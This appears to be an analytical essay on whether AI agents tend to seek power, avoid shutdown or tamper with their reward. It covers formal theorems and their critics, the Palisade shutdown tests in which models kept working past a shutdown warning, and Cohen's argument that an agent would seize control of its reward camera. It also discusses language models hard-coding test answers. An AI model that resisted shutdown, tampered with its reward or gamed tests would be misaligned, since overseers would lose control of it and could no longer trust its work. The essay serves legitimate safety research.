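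Symmetry is also a stronger assumption than the word "ignorance" suggests, since it makes an agent as likely to have monstrous values as decent ones. Thorstad gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these at 1 and −100, and he doesn't think he could just as easily have valued them the other way round. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most permuted variants of his values would favour a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one.

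Tarsney can accept this, because he claims only that his theorems hold for random goals, and he says explicitly that he has not argued that real agents' goals are anything like random. But he also applies the same reasoning to agents that care about their own actions, and finds it natural to suppose that an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This assumption is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but much less so if we know that its developers tried to instil the aversion.

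Nobody seems to have assumed symmetry in order to get an alarming result. Gallow modelled desires as random and reached a largely deflationary conclusion. He told one critic that his probability distribution was the place to object, but asked which distribution the critic would use instead. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who says that "most" goals favour power, because "most" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to count them.

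How strongly we should expect one unknown agent to seek power is also a separate question from how often agents do. If you have never examined a coin, you can reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely on the next toss. But you shouldn't be confident that about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads, because the coin may be bent. Similarly, a symmetric distribution over goals might be a sensible basis for a bet about one agent of unknown origin. It doesn't justify confidence about how many of a thousand agents from the same developer will seek power, because their goals may all lean the same way.

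## Fixed goals and what training produces

In the theorems so far, an agent starts with a goal and pursues it without mistakes. In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems, first by dropping the assumption that agents choose optimally and then by modelling which goals training could produce.

### Agents that choose badly

If the agent in the corridor always went wherever the reward is lowest, it would enter the room as often as an optimal agent does. The desk, the window and the off state can have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in six orders. The 1 is in the room in four of them, and so is the 3. The count therefore cannot depend on the agent choosing well.

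*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) traces such results to a property called retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, which may be a reward function or just a number, and returns the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed permutation of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. A stronger version requires n such permutations. They must lead only to settings that the rule accepts, and no two of them may ever lead to the same setting.

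Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a rule has n such permutations, then among the permuted variants of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This is because each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two of these A-favouring settings share a partner.

For the agent that looks for the lowest reward, let A be the off state and let B contain the desk and the window. The agent turns itself off only if the off state has the reward of 1. Swapping that reward with the desk's or the window's sends the agent into the room, so n is 2. At least twice as many orders of the rewards must therefore lead into the room as to the switch, which agrees with the count of four to two. A machine is also retargetable, with n equal to 5, if it turns itself off when a dial shows 1 and enters the room when the dial shows any number from 2 to 6. It would not be retargetable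 if it turned itself off whatever the dial showed.

Which way the tendency goes depends on what the parameter describes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down are fatal. If the parameter describes a reward for each first action, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many variants favour a fatal action as favour climbing down, so most of these agents die. If the parameter describes rewards for the picture on the screen a thousand steps later, most variants favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more pictures. As with the pixel-flipping agent, the tendency to survive requires an agent that chooses actions for their outcomes.

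Ability also matters, since changing the rewards cannot redirect an agent to a place it is unable to find. According to Turner and Tadepalli, the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room of the game, whatever rewards are chosen. An agent trained with an algorithm that explores better might stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, and conclude that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power. They call part of this reasoning speculative.

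We still can't infer from the theorem what one trained system will do, because the theorem is a count over possible settings and a developer uses only one of them. A taxi is highly retargetable, and most addresses in a city are outside the centre, but a passenger who asks for the central station will still get there. Developers also want retargetability because they need it to steer a system towards the goals they have in mind. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

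The taxi comparison overstates how much control developers have over a system's goal, though. A passenger names a destination and the driver understands it, but developers can only reward behaviour and may not know what goal the system has learned.

### Goals that fit the training

In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level would have produced the same behaviour throughout training.

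Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a theorem about this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these functions, with each equally likely.

After training, the agent is in a new situation. One action shuts it down. The others lead to places it never visited in training, and it cannot return to any place it did visit. Rewards are never negative, and the agent is patient. It receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can keep returning to some of the other places and collect their rewards each time.

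With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in one place forever is worth 10 times that place's reward, while shutdown gives its reward only once. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 0.5 for the place, shutting down is worth 8 and staying is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards, shutting down is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 80, so the agent stays. The swap reverses every decision to shut down, because the agent only chooses shutdown when it has the larger reward, and the swap gives that reward to the place, where the agent receives it repeatedly.

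Krakovna and Kramar argue that a goal that fits the training still fits it after the values of shutdown and another state are swapped, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are n such other states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

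### Penalties and unopened doors

The paper ends with a list of simplifying assumptions for future work to relax. One is that rewards are never negative, and without it the result can reverse. Suppose the agent can shut down, stay at the desk or stay at the window, with the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in any order and the same discount rate. Shutting down is worth at most 3 and staying on is worth at least 20, so the agent stays on whatever the order. Now subtract 4 from each reward, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Shutting down is then worth at least −3 and staying on at most −10, so the agent shuts down whatever the order. The reversal depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so subtracting a constant would make no difference. Negative rewards are common in practice, since developers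 often give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it finish quickly.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to the training states. To show that the swapped goal still fits the training, they also need to assume that the agent could not have got from the training states to the new ones. Suppose that the building where the agent trained had a door it never opened, with the off switch and a comfortable room behind it. A goal with a fairly high reward for shutdown might fit the training, because the agent had something better to do on its own side of the door. But the swap moves that reward to the room, where the agent could collect it repeatedly. An agent with the new goal might therefore have gone through the door during training, in which case the new goal doesn't fit the training. CoinRun avoids this problem because a player cannot walk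 from one level into another where the coin is somewhere else.

### How likely each goal is

The most important assumption is that all compatible goals are equally likely. Suppose there are ten types of goal, one of which favours shutdown. If they are equally likely, the agent shuts down with probability 1/10. If training makes the shutdown type nine times as likely as each of the others, the probability is 9/(9 + 9), or 1/2. If it makes that type 81 times as likely, the probability is 9/10. In general, if n types favour staying on and the shutdown type is w times as likely as each of them, the agent shuts down with probability w/(w + n). The proof gives us n, but nothing in it supports setting w to 1, as equal weighting does.

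In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the choice is implausible. As in his example of the old lady, listing more possible misdeeds shouldn't make decent behaviour less likely. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need separate training not to steal an unattended albino snake. Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. He expects that a system could work out in the same way that it should honour a shutdown request.

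Turner, who had come to reject counting arguments of this kind by 2024, has endorsed a comparison with ordinary learning. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Such networks learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. If every function that fit were equally likely, the network should have failed on new problems. It would be better to weight each function by how many settings of the network's internal parameters produce it, and there is some evidence that this approximates what training finds. But nobody knows how to do this calculation for the goals of a large model.

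CoinRun is evidence for both sides. The agent learned a goal that its designers had not intended, even though they had rewarded exactly what they wanted. But that goal was simple and had always gone together with the reward, although training was also compatible with countless arbitrary goals, such as reaching the coin in familiar levels and jumping on the spot in all others. To estimate w for shutdown, we would need to know which simple goals fit a system's training and whether they give it a reason to stay on.

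### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's more general objection to counting permuted variants is what he calls motivational inertness. In the environment with a shutdown state and two rooms, he considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left room at 2, each spot in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s produces an agent that goes right, and swapping the 3 with the 2 on the upper left spot produces one that goes left. But the original agent acts on its own values, so the existence of these variants doesn't affect what it does.

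In his 2024 paper, Thorstad considers two ways the variants might still be relevant. First, the agent may be unsure what its reward function is. If so, it already accounts for this uncertainty when it calculates expected reward, and counting variants adds nothing. Second, the agent could easily have turned out differently if its designers or training environment had been slightly different. Thorstad thinks this interpretation assumes designer neutrality, his name for the theorists' lack of assumptions about designers. If designers can partly steer a system away from disastrous goals, many of the variants were never likely.

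The best reply is that even excellent designers could produce Krakovna and Kramar's agent. In their model, the training reward can be exactly right, as it was in CoinRun, and the agent can still learn the wrong goal because several goals fit the same behaviour. Designers can test a system only in the situations they think of and can create. So the permuted variants can represent possibilities that the designers' evidence doesn't rule out, and need not represent careless design.

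This reply answers the complaint about designers, but it doesn't justify treating the remaining goals as equally likely. Thorstad argues that broad training and moral understanding make dramatic errors much less likely. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model knows what people want, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since an agent that knew the right answer without caring about it would have a reason to give the same reply.

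In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post about the pixel-flipping agent, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that developers usually use reward to calculate how to update a network. He exempted his paper with Tadepalli from part of this criticism because it had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. Elsewhere he has said that the theorems may still be informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. The proofs remain valid, but Turner conceded much of what critics had said about the step from reward functions to real systems.

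### Keeping a goal

Even if training does produce a goal, the agent may not keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler raise a timing problem for goal preservation, which is that instrumental rationality requires agents only to take the necessary means to the goals they have at the time. A machine that makes paperclips until noon and then loses that goal would never be irrational. Before noon it does everything its goal requires, and when it stops making paperclips after noon, it no longer has a goal that requires them.

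One answer is that an agent may have to choose beforehand whether its goal will change. Suppose that at 11 o'clock an engineer offers the machine an update that will make it care about staples from noon onwards. The machine makes 100 paperclips an hour and has ten hours left to run, so it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it refuses and 100 if it accepts. It still has its original goal when it chooses, so if it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it will refuse. The timing problem therefore shows that an agent can lose a goal without being irrational, but not that a maximiser would agree to lose one. A maximiser that foresaw the loss would also have a reason to prevent it if it could do so without giving up many paperclips.

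Gallow finds a weak bias towards preserving present desires, which gives this answer some support. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as bad for an agent whatever its goal, relies on that finding.

Goals that change may even make an agent more inclined to keep its options open. A traveller who doesn't know whether she will want to come home on Friday or Sunday has a reason to buy a flexible ticket. An agent that expects its goals to change has a similar reason to avoid being switched off, but only if it cares now about satisfying the goals it will have later. The timing problem is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that agents will resist changes to their goals than to the claim that they will avoid shutdown.

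### Shutdown tests

Researchers have begun to test whether language models resist being shut down. Thorstad regards a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research as the most comprehensive so far. The team gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

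The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

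Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the result in 2025 with three leading models. When they clarified that the models could let the shutdown happen by asking for the next problem, the models stopped resisting altogether. The models also stopped when the researchers told them the shutdown was happening because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

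Thorstad accepts that the Palisade results are some evidence of resistance in some situations. But he points out that they come from one study of one task, in which nothing harmful would have happened if the model had stayed on. He also says that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. This is fair for the runs in which the researchers told the models to comply. But without that instruction, the three most capable models all usually resisted, and people will not always remember to include the instruction.

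### From behaviour to mechanism

The theorems predict that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and in the basic version of the Palisade test the most capable models did. But they may not have done so for the reason the theorems give. The models had instructions to solve a list of problems, and they may have resisted shutdown because developers train models hard to finish what users ask of them. They may also have been unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. All three explanations predict resistance in the basic test, so the high rates give us little reason to prefer any one of them.

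In one respect, the explanation that the model resisted shutdown to finish its task favours Bostrom's older, informal argument for instrumental convergence. A model that is off cannot solve the remaining problems, so staying on is a means to the goal the user gave it. The counting theorems instead derive their prediction from the large share of possible goals that favour staying on. In the Palisade test, the user supplied the goal, and that goal alone gave the model a reason to resist.

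Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is more informative about motives. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted at least as much once it learned that it would be wiped, but resistance disappeared. A model that only wanted somebody to solve the problems would have had less reason to resist, since a more capable system was about to take over. A model that had been confused would comply once the instructions made sense. The result is therefore evidence against a desire to survive, at least in these models and on this task, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

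To test the counting mechanism, researchers would have to vary what it depends on, for example by training many agents on different goals and changing how many distinct outcomes an agent can reach by staying on. If the mechanism is real, more agents should avoid shutdown as the number of outcomes grows, as long as their training does not determine how they value those outcomes. Schlatter and colleagues did not test the mechanism this way, because they gave every model the same kind of task and the same threat of shutdown.

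*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested sixteen versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. Each version responded to the same 76 written scenarios, which covered behaviour such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for reasoning of this kind, and the researchers counted the replies that scored at least 0.5.

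| Stage of training | Share of replies counted |
|---|---:|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. More than half of the rise came before this stage, and by the end the rate was below where it had started, although one might expect such training to teach a model to seek whatever helps it succeed. A larger version of the model also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after the first stage.

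These figures need some caution. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same replies, and the two judges agreed on only 69% of them on average and on 55% at the peak. The average score fell from 0.30 after the first stage to 0.22 at the end, a much smaller drop than in the share of replies counted. The researchers also limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which may have cut off more of the later versions' answers if those versions reasoned at greater length. Finally, writing about evading shutdown in an imagined scenario is not the same as doing it.

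The comparison between the first stage and the final version is more reliable because the scenarios were the same. Thirteen scenarios drew such reasoning after the first stage but not at the end, and only three changed in the other direction. If Krakovna and Kramar's equal weighting were right, practice at mathematics and programming should not have changed how the model valued outcomes in scenarios far from anything it had practised. If the scores measure anything close to the model's goals, training changed how it weighted those outcomes.

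## Reward tampering

The models discussed so far treat an agent's reward as a fact about the states it visits. In practice, some device has to measure what the agent has achieved, convert the measurement to a number and send it to the learning program, and an agent might interfere with any of these steps. In reward tampering, an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task its designers wanted to reward. A single assumption about how the agent compares possible futures can determine whether it has a reason to tamper.

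### The old function or the new one

Suppose a robot sorts one parcel per step, has ten steps left, and has a reward function that gives 1 point for each sorted parcel. If it keeps sorting, it gets 10 points. It could instead spend one step rewriting the reward function to give 5 points for each of the nine remaining steps even if it does nothing, and then stop work. Tampering scores 45 under the rewritten function, so a robot that uses that function to compare the two plans will tamper. A robot that uses the present function will keep sorting, because tampering scores 0 when no parcels are sorted. Both robots predict the future correctly and differ only in which function they use to compare the plans.

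In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues study this choice in general. At each step, their agent acts in the world and also chooses its utility function for the next step. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

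The need for foresight is easiest to see if the robot can sort a parcel and rewrite its function in the same step, which their model allows. Suppose the robot judges outcomes by its present function but wrongly expects to keep sorting after the rewrite. It expects 10 whether or not it rewrites the function, so it has no reason to avoid the rewrite. In fact, it would sort one parcel and then stop, which is worth only 1 by the present function. A robot that foresaw this would leave the function alone, because it would expect 10 without the rewrite and only 1 with it.

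Everitt and his co-authors also describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move and give itself a utility function that always returns 1. If it evaluates outcomes with the new function, the only remaining threat to its utility is that somebody might change the function back.

In their model, the agent can make any modification at any time, which real machines cannot do. But this idealisation makes the reassuring result stronger. If an agent with unlimited opportunities to modify itself declines them all, an agent with fewer opportunities will decline those too. The result also improves on an earlier theorem by Hibbard, who showed only that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues show that all its optimal policies essentially avoid it, which matters for safety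 because the agent might follow any of them.

They also make the more questionable assumption that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, though they describe it as mainly technical. Suppose a rival firm can inspect the robot's code and offers to sort twenty parcels if the robot rewrites its reward function. Under its current reward function, the rewrite is worth at least 20 and sorting alone is worth 10, so the robot accepts. The result therefore fails if other people can see an agent's goal and are willing to give it something it values in return for changing that goal.

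A robot that judges by its present reward function also creates a problem for designers, because it has a reason to stop engineers from correcting that function, just as the paperclip machine refuses an update that would make it care about staples.

### Tampering with the inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and other colleagues later distinguished tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each choice or event to whatever it directly affects. An agent may have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's choice through that thing to the agent's reward. For example, *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* discusses a recommender system that optimises for likes. Its recommendations affect users' preferences,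 which affect what they like, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those preferences.

One path leads from the robot's choice to the later reward function, and from there to the later reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter summarize this work in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, where they recommend a principle they call current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). The agent predicts what will happen and scores the prediction with its current reward function. The later function then has no effect on the score, which breaks the path.

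The principle doesn't prevent tampering with the reward function's inputs. Suppose the function counts sorted parcels in a camera image, and the robot can spend one step hanging a photograph of five sorted parcels in front of the camera. The present function will then give a reward of 5 at each of the nine remaining steps. Because tampering earns 45 even under the present function, the robot hangs up the photograph.

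One remedy is to let the utility function depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, which the 2016 paper mentions as an advantage of utility functions over ordinary rewards. For example, the designers could give no credit for images the robot sees after hanging something in front of the camera. But they would have to know which actions corrupt the image, and that is much harder in the real world than in a diagram.

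### A box and a camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an agent that has to learn how its environment works and might tamper with its inputs. To show that the tampering doesn't come from a badly chosen goal, they imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the camera's image, and a computer gives that number to the agent as its reward.

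In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent might form about its reward. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. These two numbers have always been the same, so the agent's past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well.

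The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If the agent receives a reward of 0.9, the distal hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent does best by controlling the camera's input, even if the world gets worse.

An interviewer suggested holding up such papers during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that this message must also reach the agent through some device, such as a button that marks a reward as wrong. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which still fits all the evidence. He thought this approach might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he wanted researchers to look into that possibility.

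The argument also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets its goal by watching what people do and trying to infer what they are aiming at. The agent may conclude that people act for the good of the person concerned, or that they act so that the machine will record humanlike actions. An agent that adopted the second conclusion, the proximal hypothesis, would have a reason to take control of the recording. However, Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss that hypothesis in this setting.

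### The six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne number the assumptions behind their argument. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human.
2. An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
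3. The agent is not likely to start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs the agent little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

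Given Assumption 1, the agent considers the proximal hypothesis, and the next three assumptions lead it to run the experiment. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step, could receive 1 per step by controlling the camera, and gives up one step's reward to run the experiment. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a 10% chance and has 1,000 steps left afterward, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, which is more than the 0.6 it gives up. If only five steps remain, the expected gain is 0.2, so the experiment isn't worthwhile. It also isn't worthwhile with 1,000 steps left if the agent gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, because the expected gain is then 0.0000004.

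This calculation assumes that the agent could safely control the camera afterwards, so it needs assumptions 5 and 6. Cohen expects people to shut down an agent they catch tampering. If shutdown would leave the agent with no further reward, and it now earns 0.6 per step, it will try to seize the camera only if its chance of success is above 60%. Under assumption 5, the agent has a way to succeed, and under assumption 6, it can win against people who try to stop it.

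The argument concludes that catastrophe follows from what the agent does with its advantage. According to Cohen, it would keep using resources to make its control slightly more secure, for example by building a defence against comets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk to one in ten million. People would want some of the same energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes this conclusion as "subject to two assumptions". The whole argument needs six assumptions, though two may be a fair count for the last step.

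Cohen also argues that other advanced AI systems would be poor guards. Each would intervene in its own reward if it could, so the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### Agents that don't fit the assumptions

For several of these assumptions, Cohen describes an agent that violates it:

| Assumption | Agent | Why the argument fails |
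|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pessimistic agent | It avoids novel plans that might go badly |
| 2 | Quantilizer | It chooses among things a person might do |
| 3 | Agent that knows only chess | The proximal hypothesis is far more complicated |
| 4 | Myopic agent | A test uses up too much of the time it cares about |
| 5 | Myopic agent sealed in with its operator | It has no way to affect the outside world in time |

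The pessimistic agent considers a range of plausible hypotheses and values each plan according to the least favourable one. Suppose seizing the camera would bring a reward of 1 if the camera determines the reward and 0.3 if the box does, because the takeover makes the world worse. Carrying on as usual brings 0.6 either way. An ordinary agent that considers the hypotheses equally likely values the takeover at 0.65 and prefers it. The pessimistic agent values it at 0.3 and carries on as usual. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead and learns from this which actions are safe.

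A quantilizer imitates a person, but only the best of what that person might do, such as the top 10% by reward. Cohen points out that a much stricter cutoff can cause problems in unfamiliar situations. A good model of a person might give a strange action a probability of one in a million simply because it can't rule the action out. A quantilizer that selects the top one in a trillion could then choose that action even though no person would.

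A chess program has little reason to model itself as being on a planet where a computer keeps the score, and that hypothesis would be hard to test through chess moves. Cohen doesn't expect this to hold for agents that do most economically useful work, because they need detailed knowledge of computers and cameras anyway.

Myopic agents care only about rewards in the near future. To judge whether an agent that cares only about the next hour is safe, we would have to ask whether anyone could take over the world in an hour. If the agent could stop the clock that ends the hour, we would also have to ask how long stopping it would take. Cohen proposes making assumption 5 fail by sealing the operator and the agent in a room. The agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The session ends early if sensors detect a possible leak. The agent might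 still flatter or mislead the operator, but it would gain nothing from what happens outside after the operator leaves.

The table has no entry for assumptions 1 and 6, which mostly describe how capable the agent is. A designer could avoid these assumptions by building a less capable agent, but people who want capable agents would have to give up that goal.

### Does training by reward produce a desire for reward?

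Cohen's agent picks actions to maximise reward. Turner disputed this picture in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If developers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such an agent, because reward is a signal that changes the network, which may learn to pursue something else, such as pizza.

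In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods. These methods make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them, and the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. In a simple version, the average push towards an action is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 when it sorts and 45 when it rewrites the function, and tries the rewrite once in a million runs. The push towards rewriting is the probability of rewriting times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, or about 0.000001 × 35 = 0.000035. If the robot already rewrites the function half the time, the average reward is 27.5 and the push is 0.5 × 17.5 = 8.75. Training can therefore quickly strengthen an existing habit of tampering but may never start one. A robot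 that plans with an accurate model can compare the two rewards and tamper without having tried it before.

One of the main replies to Turner is based on this difference. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for theorems or experiments showing which algorithms these are.

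But even an agent that plans may not choose the plan that would bring the most reward. *Reward Function Design* discusses actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another learns to estimate how much reward they will bring. The agent usually judges an ambitious plan by this estimate, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. If the robot has only earned reward by sorting, its estimate for rewriting its reward function could be close to zero.

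Cohen's own reply is to imagine an agent that developers put into one new video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must learn what counts as success in the first few attempts, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

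Cohen thinks some of the disagreement is verbal. Turner would describe a chess program as wanting to win at chess, whereas Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning at chess and has an enormous bias against other hypotheses. Both descriptions predict the same moves. Cohen prefers his own because designers can see from it which bias an agent needs to avoid tampering with its reward. But his description also treats wanting reward as the normal case and any other goal as a kind of bias, which Turner disputes.

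People are the obvious counterexample. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on what actually happens. It hasn't had time to adapt human desires to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined sperm banks before any existed. This may be true of future algorithms, but the case for reward-seeking then depends on training methods that select against every other goal very efficiently.

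### Reward hacking in language models

Some of Turner's critics think language models' frequent reward hacking already shows that he is wrong. For example, a developer asks a model for a program that adds numbers and checks that the program returns 4 for 2 + 2 and 8 for 3 + 5. The model writes a program that simply returns those two answers.

On his website TurnTrout, Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" has covered two kinds of behaviour since a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. One is reward optimization, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and the other is specification gaming, in which it finds an unintended way to produce output that earns more reward. Turner considers nearly all observed cases to be specification gaming, including the corner-cutting he saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. He admits that he almost conceded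 the point to his critics before he remembered that his essay was about reward optimization.

The distinction is a good one. A model whose goal was reward would write the fake adding program, but so would one whose only goal was to pass the tests, or one that had picked up a habit of writing code to fit the tests. The behaviour is evidence that the model isn't simply trying to do what the developer asked, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

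It also matters less for safety than Turner's reply might suggest. Cohen considers an assistant that wants only to hear its user say "perfect, that's great". This assistant doesn't care about the reward signal as such, but it still has a reason to interfere with its microphone. Cohen also dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests designers could solve the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, whereas the agent in the magic box example covers the camera even though the reward is specified perfectly.

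An older Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested tampering more directly. The researchers trained Claude in stages meant to lead it towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. The result is some support, but only for a model that is now several generations old. The experiment also covers only tampering, and Turner says there are no experimental data on other ways of optimising for reward.

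A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be aiming only to do well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else or for its own sake. The 2026 experiment by Alparslan and colleagues scored written reasoning about evading shutdown and similar behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose its reward over its task.

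Turner has proposed a more informative test. Researchers would offer a system a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward. The parcel robot, for example, would choose between turning up the counter without sorting and sorting with the counter disconnected. Turner would count his prediction as false if a system chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The tendency would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that taught the system to maximise reward.

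Turner expects no system to meet these conditions, but he is less confident than he was in 2022. He argued then that a system wouldn't know about reward at the start of reinforcement learning, so training could hardly make reward its main goal. He no longer endorses that argument. Its assumption fails for language models, which have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can reinforce any thoughts they have about it. They have also read that clever machines always pursue reward, and may act accordingly. Turner makes a second prediction, about whether a model that had never read about AI would still seek reward. Testing this would help to separate the effects of reward training from those of such stories.

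### A premise that isn't on the list

Most versions of the charge that formal models build in their conclusions don't fit Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's paper. They state their assumptions, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates one of them, which he would be unlikely to do if he had picked the assumptions to guarantee disaster. The argument isn't circular either, because none of the first four assumptions mentions an agent that loses interest in the state of the world, and it is surprising that a perfect measure of the world's goodness could produce such an agent. The last two assumptions are closer to the conclusion, since together they nearly amount to the claim that an agent with a reason to seize control would succeed.

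The assumptions also contain words such as "likely" and "probably", so the argument is less certain than a theorem. If each of the six assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 53%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. The assumptions probably aren't independent, because a very capable agent is more likely to satisfy several of them. Still, a reader who finds each one plausible could reasonably doubt the conclusion.

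A list of assumptions can also be incomplete. Cohen later noticed that an agent can't test the two hypotheses if it knows it no longer sees its rewards, so the argument also requires that a test be possible. Cohen treats this requirement as part of assumption 4, reasoning that an impossible experiment has an infinite cost.

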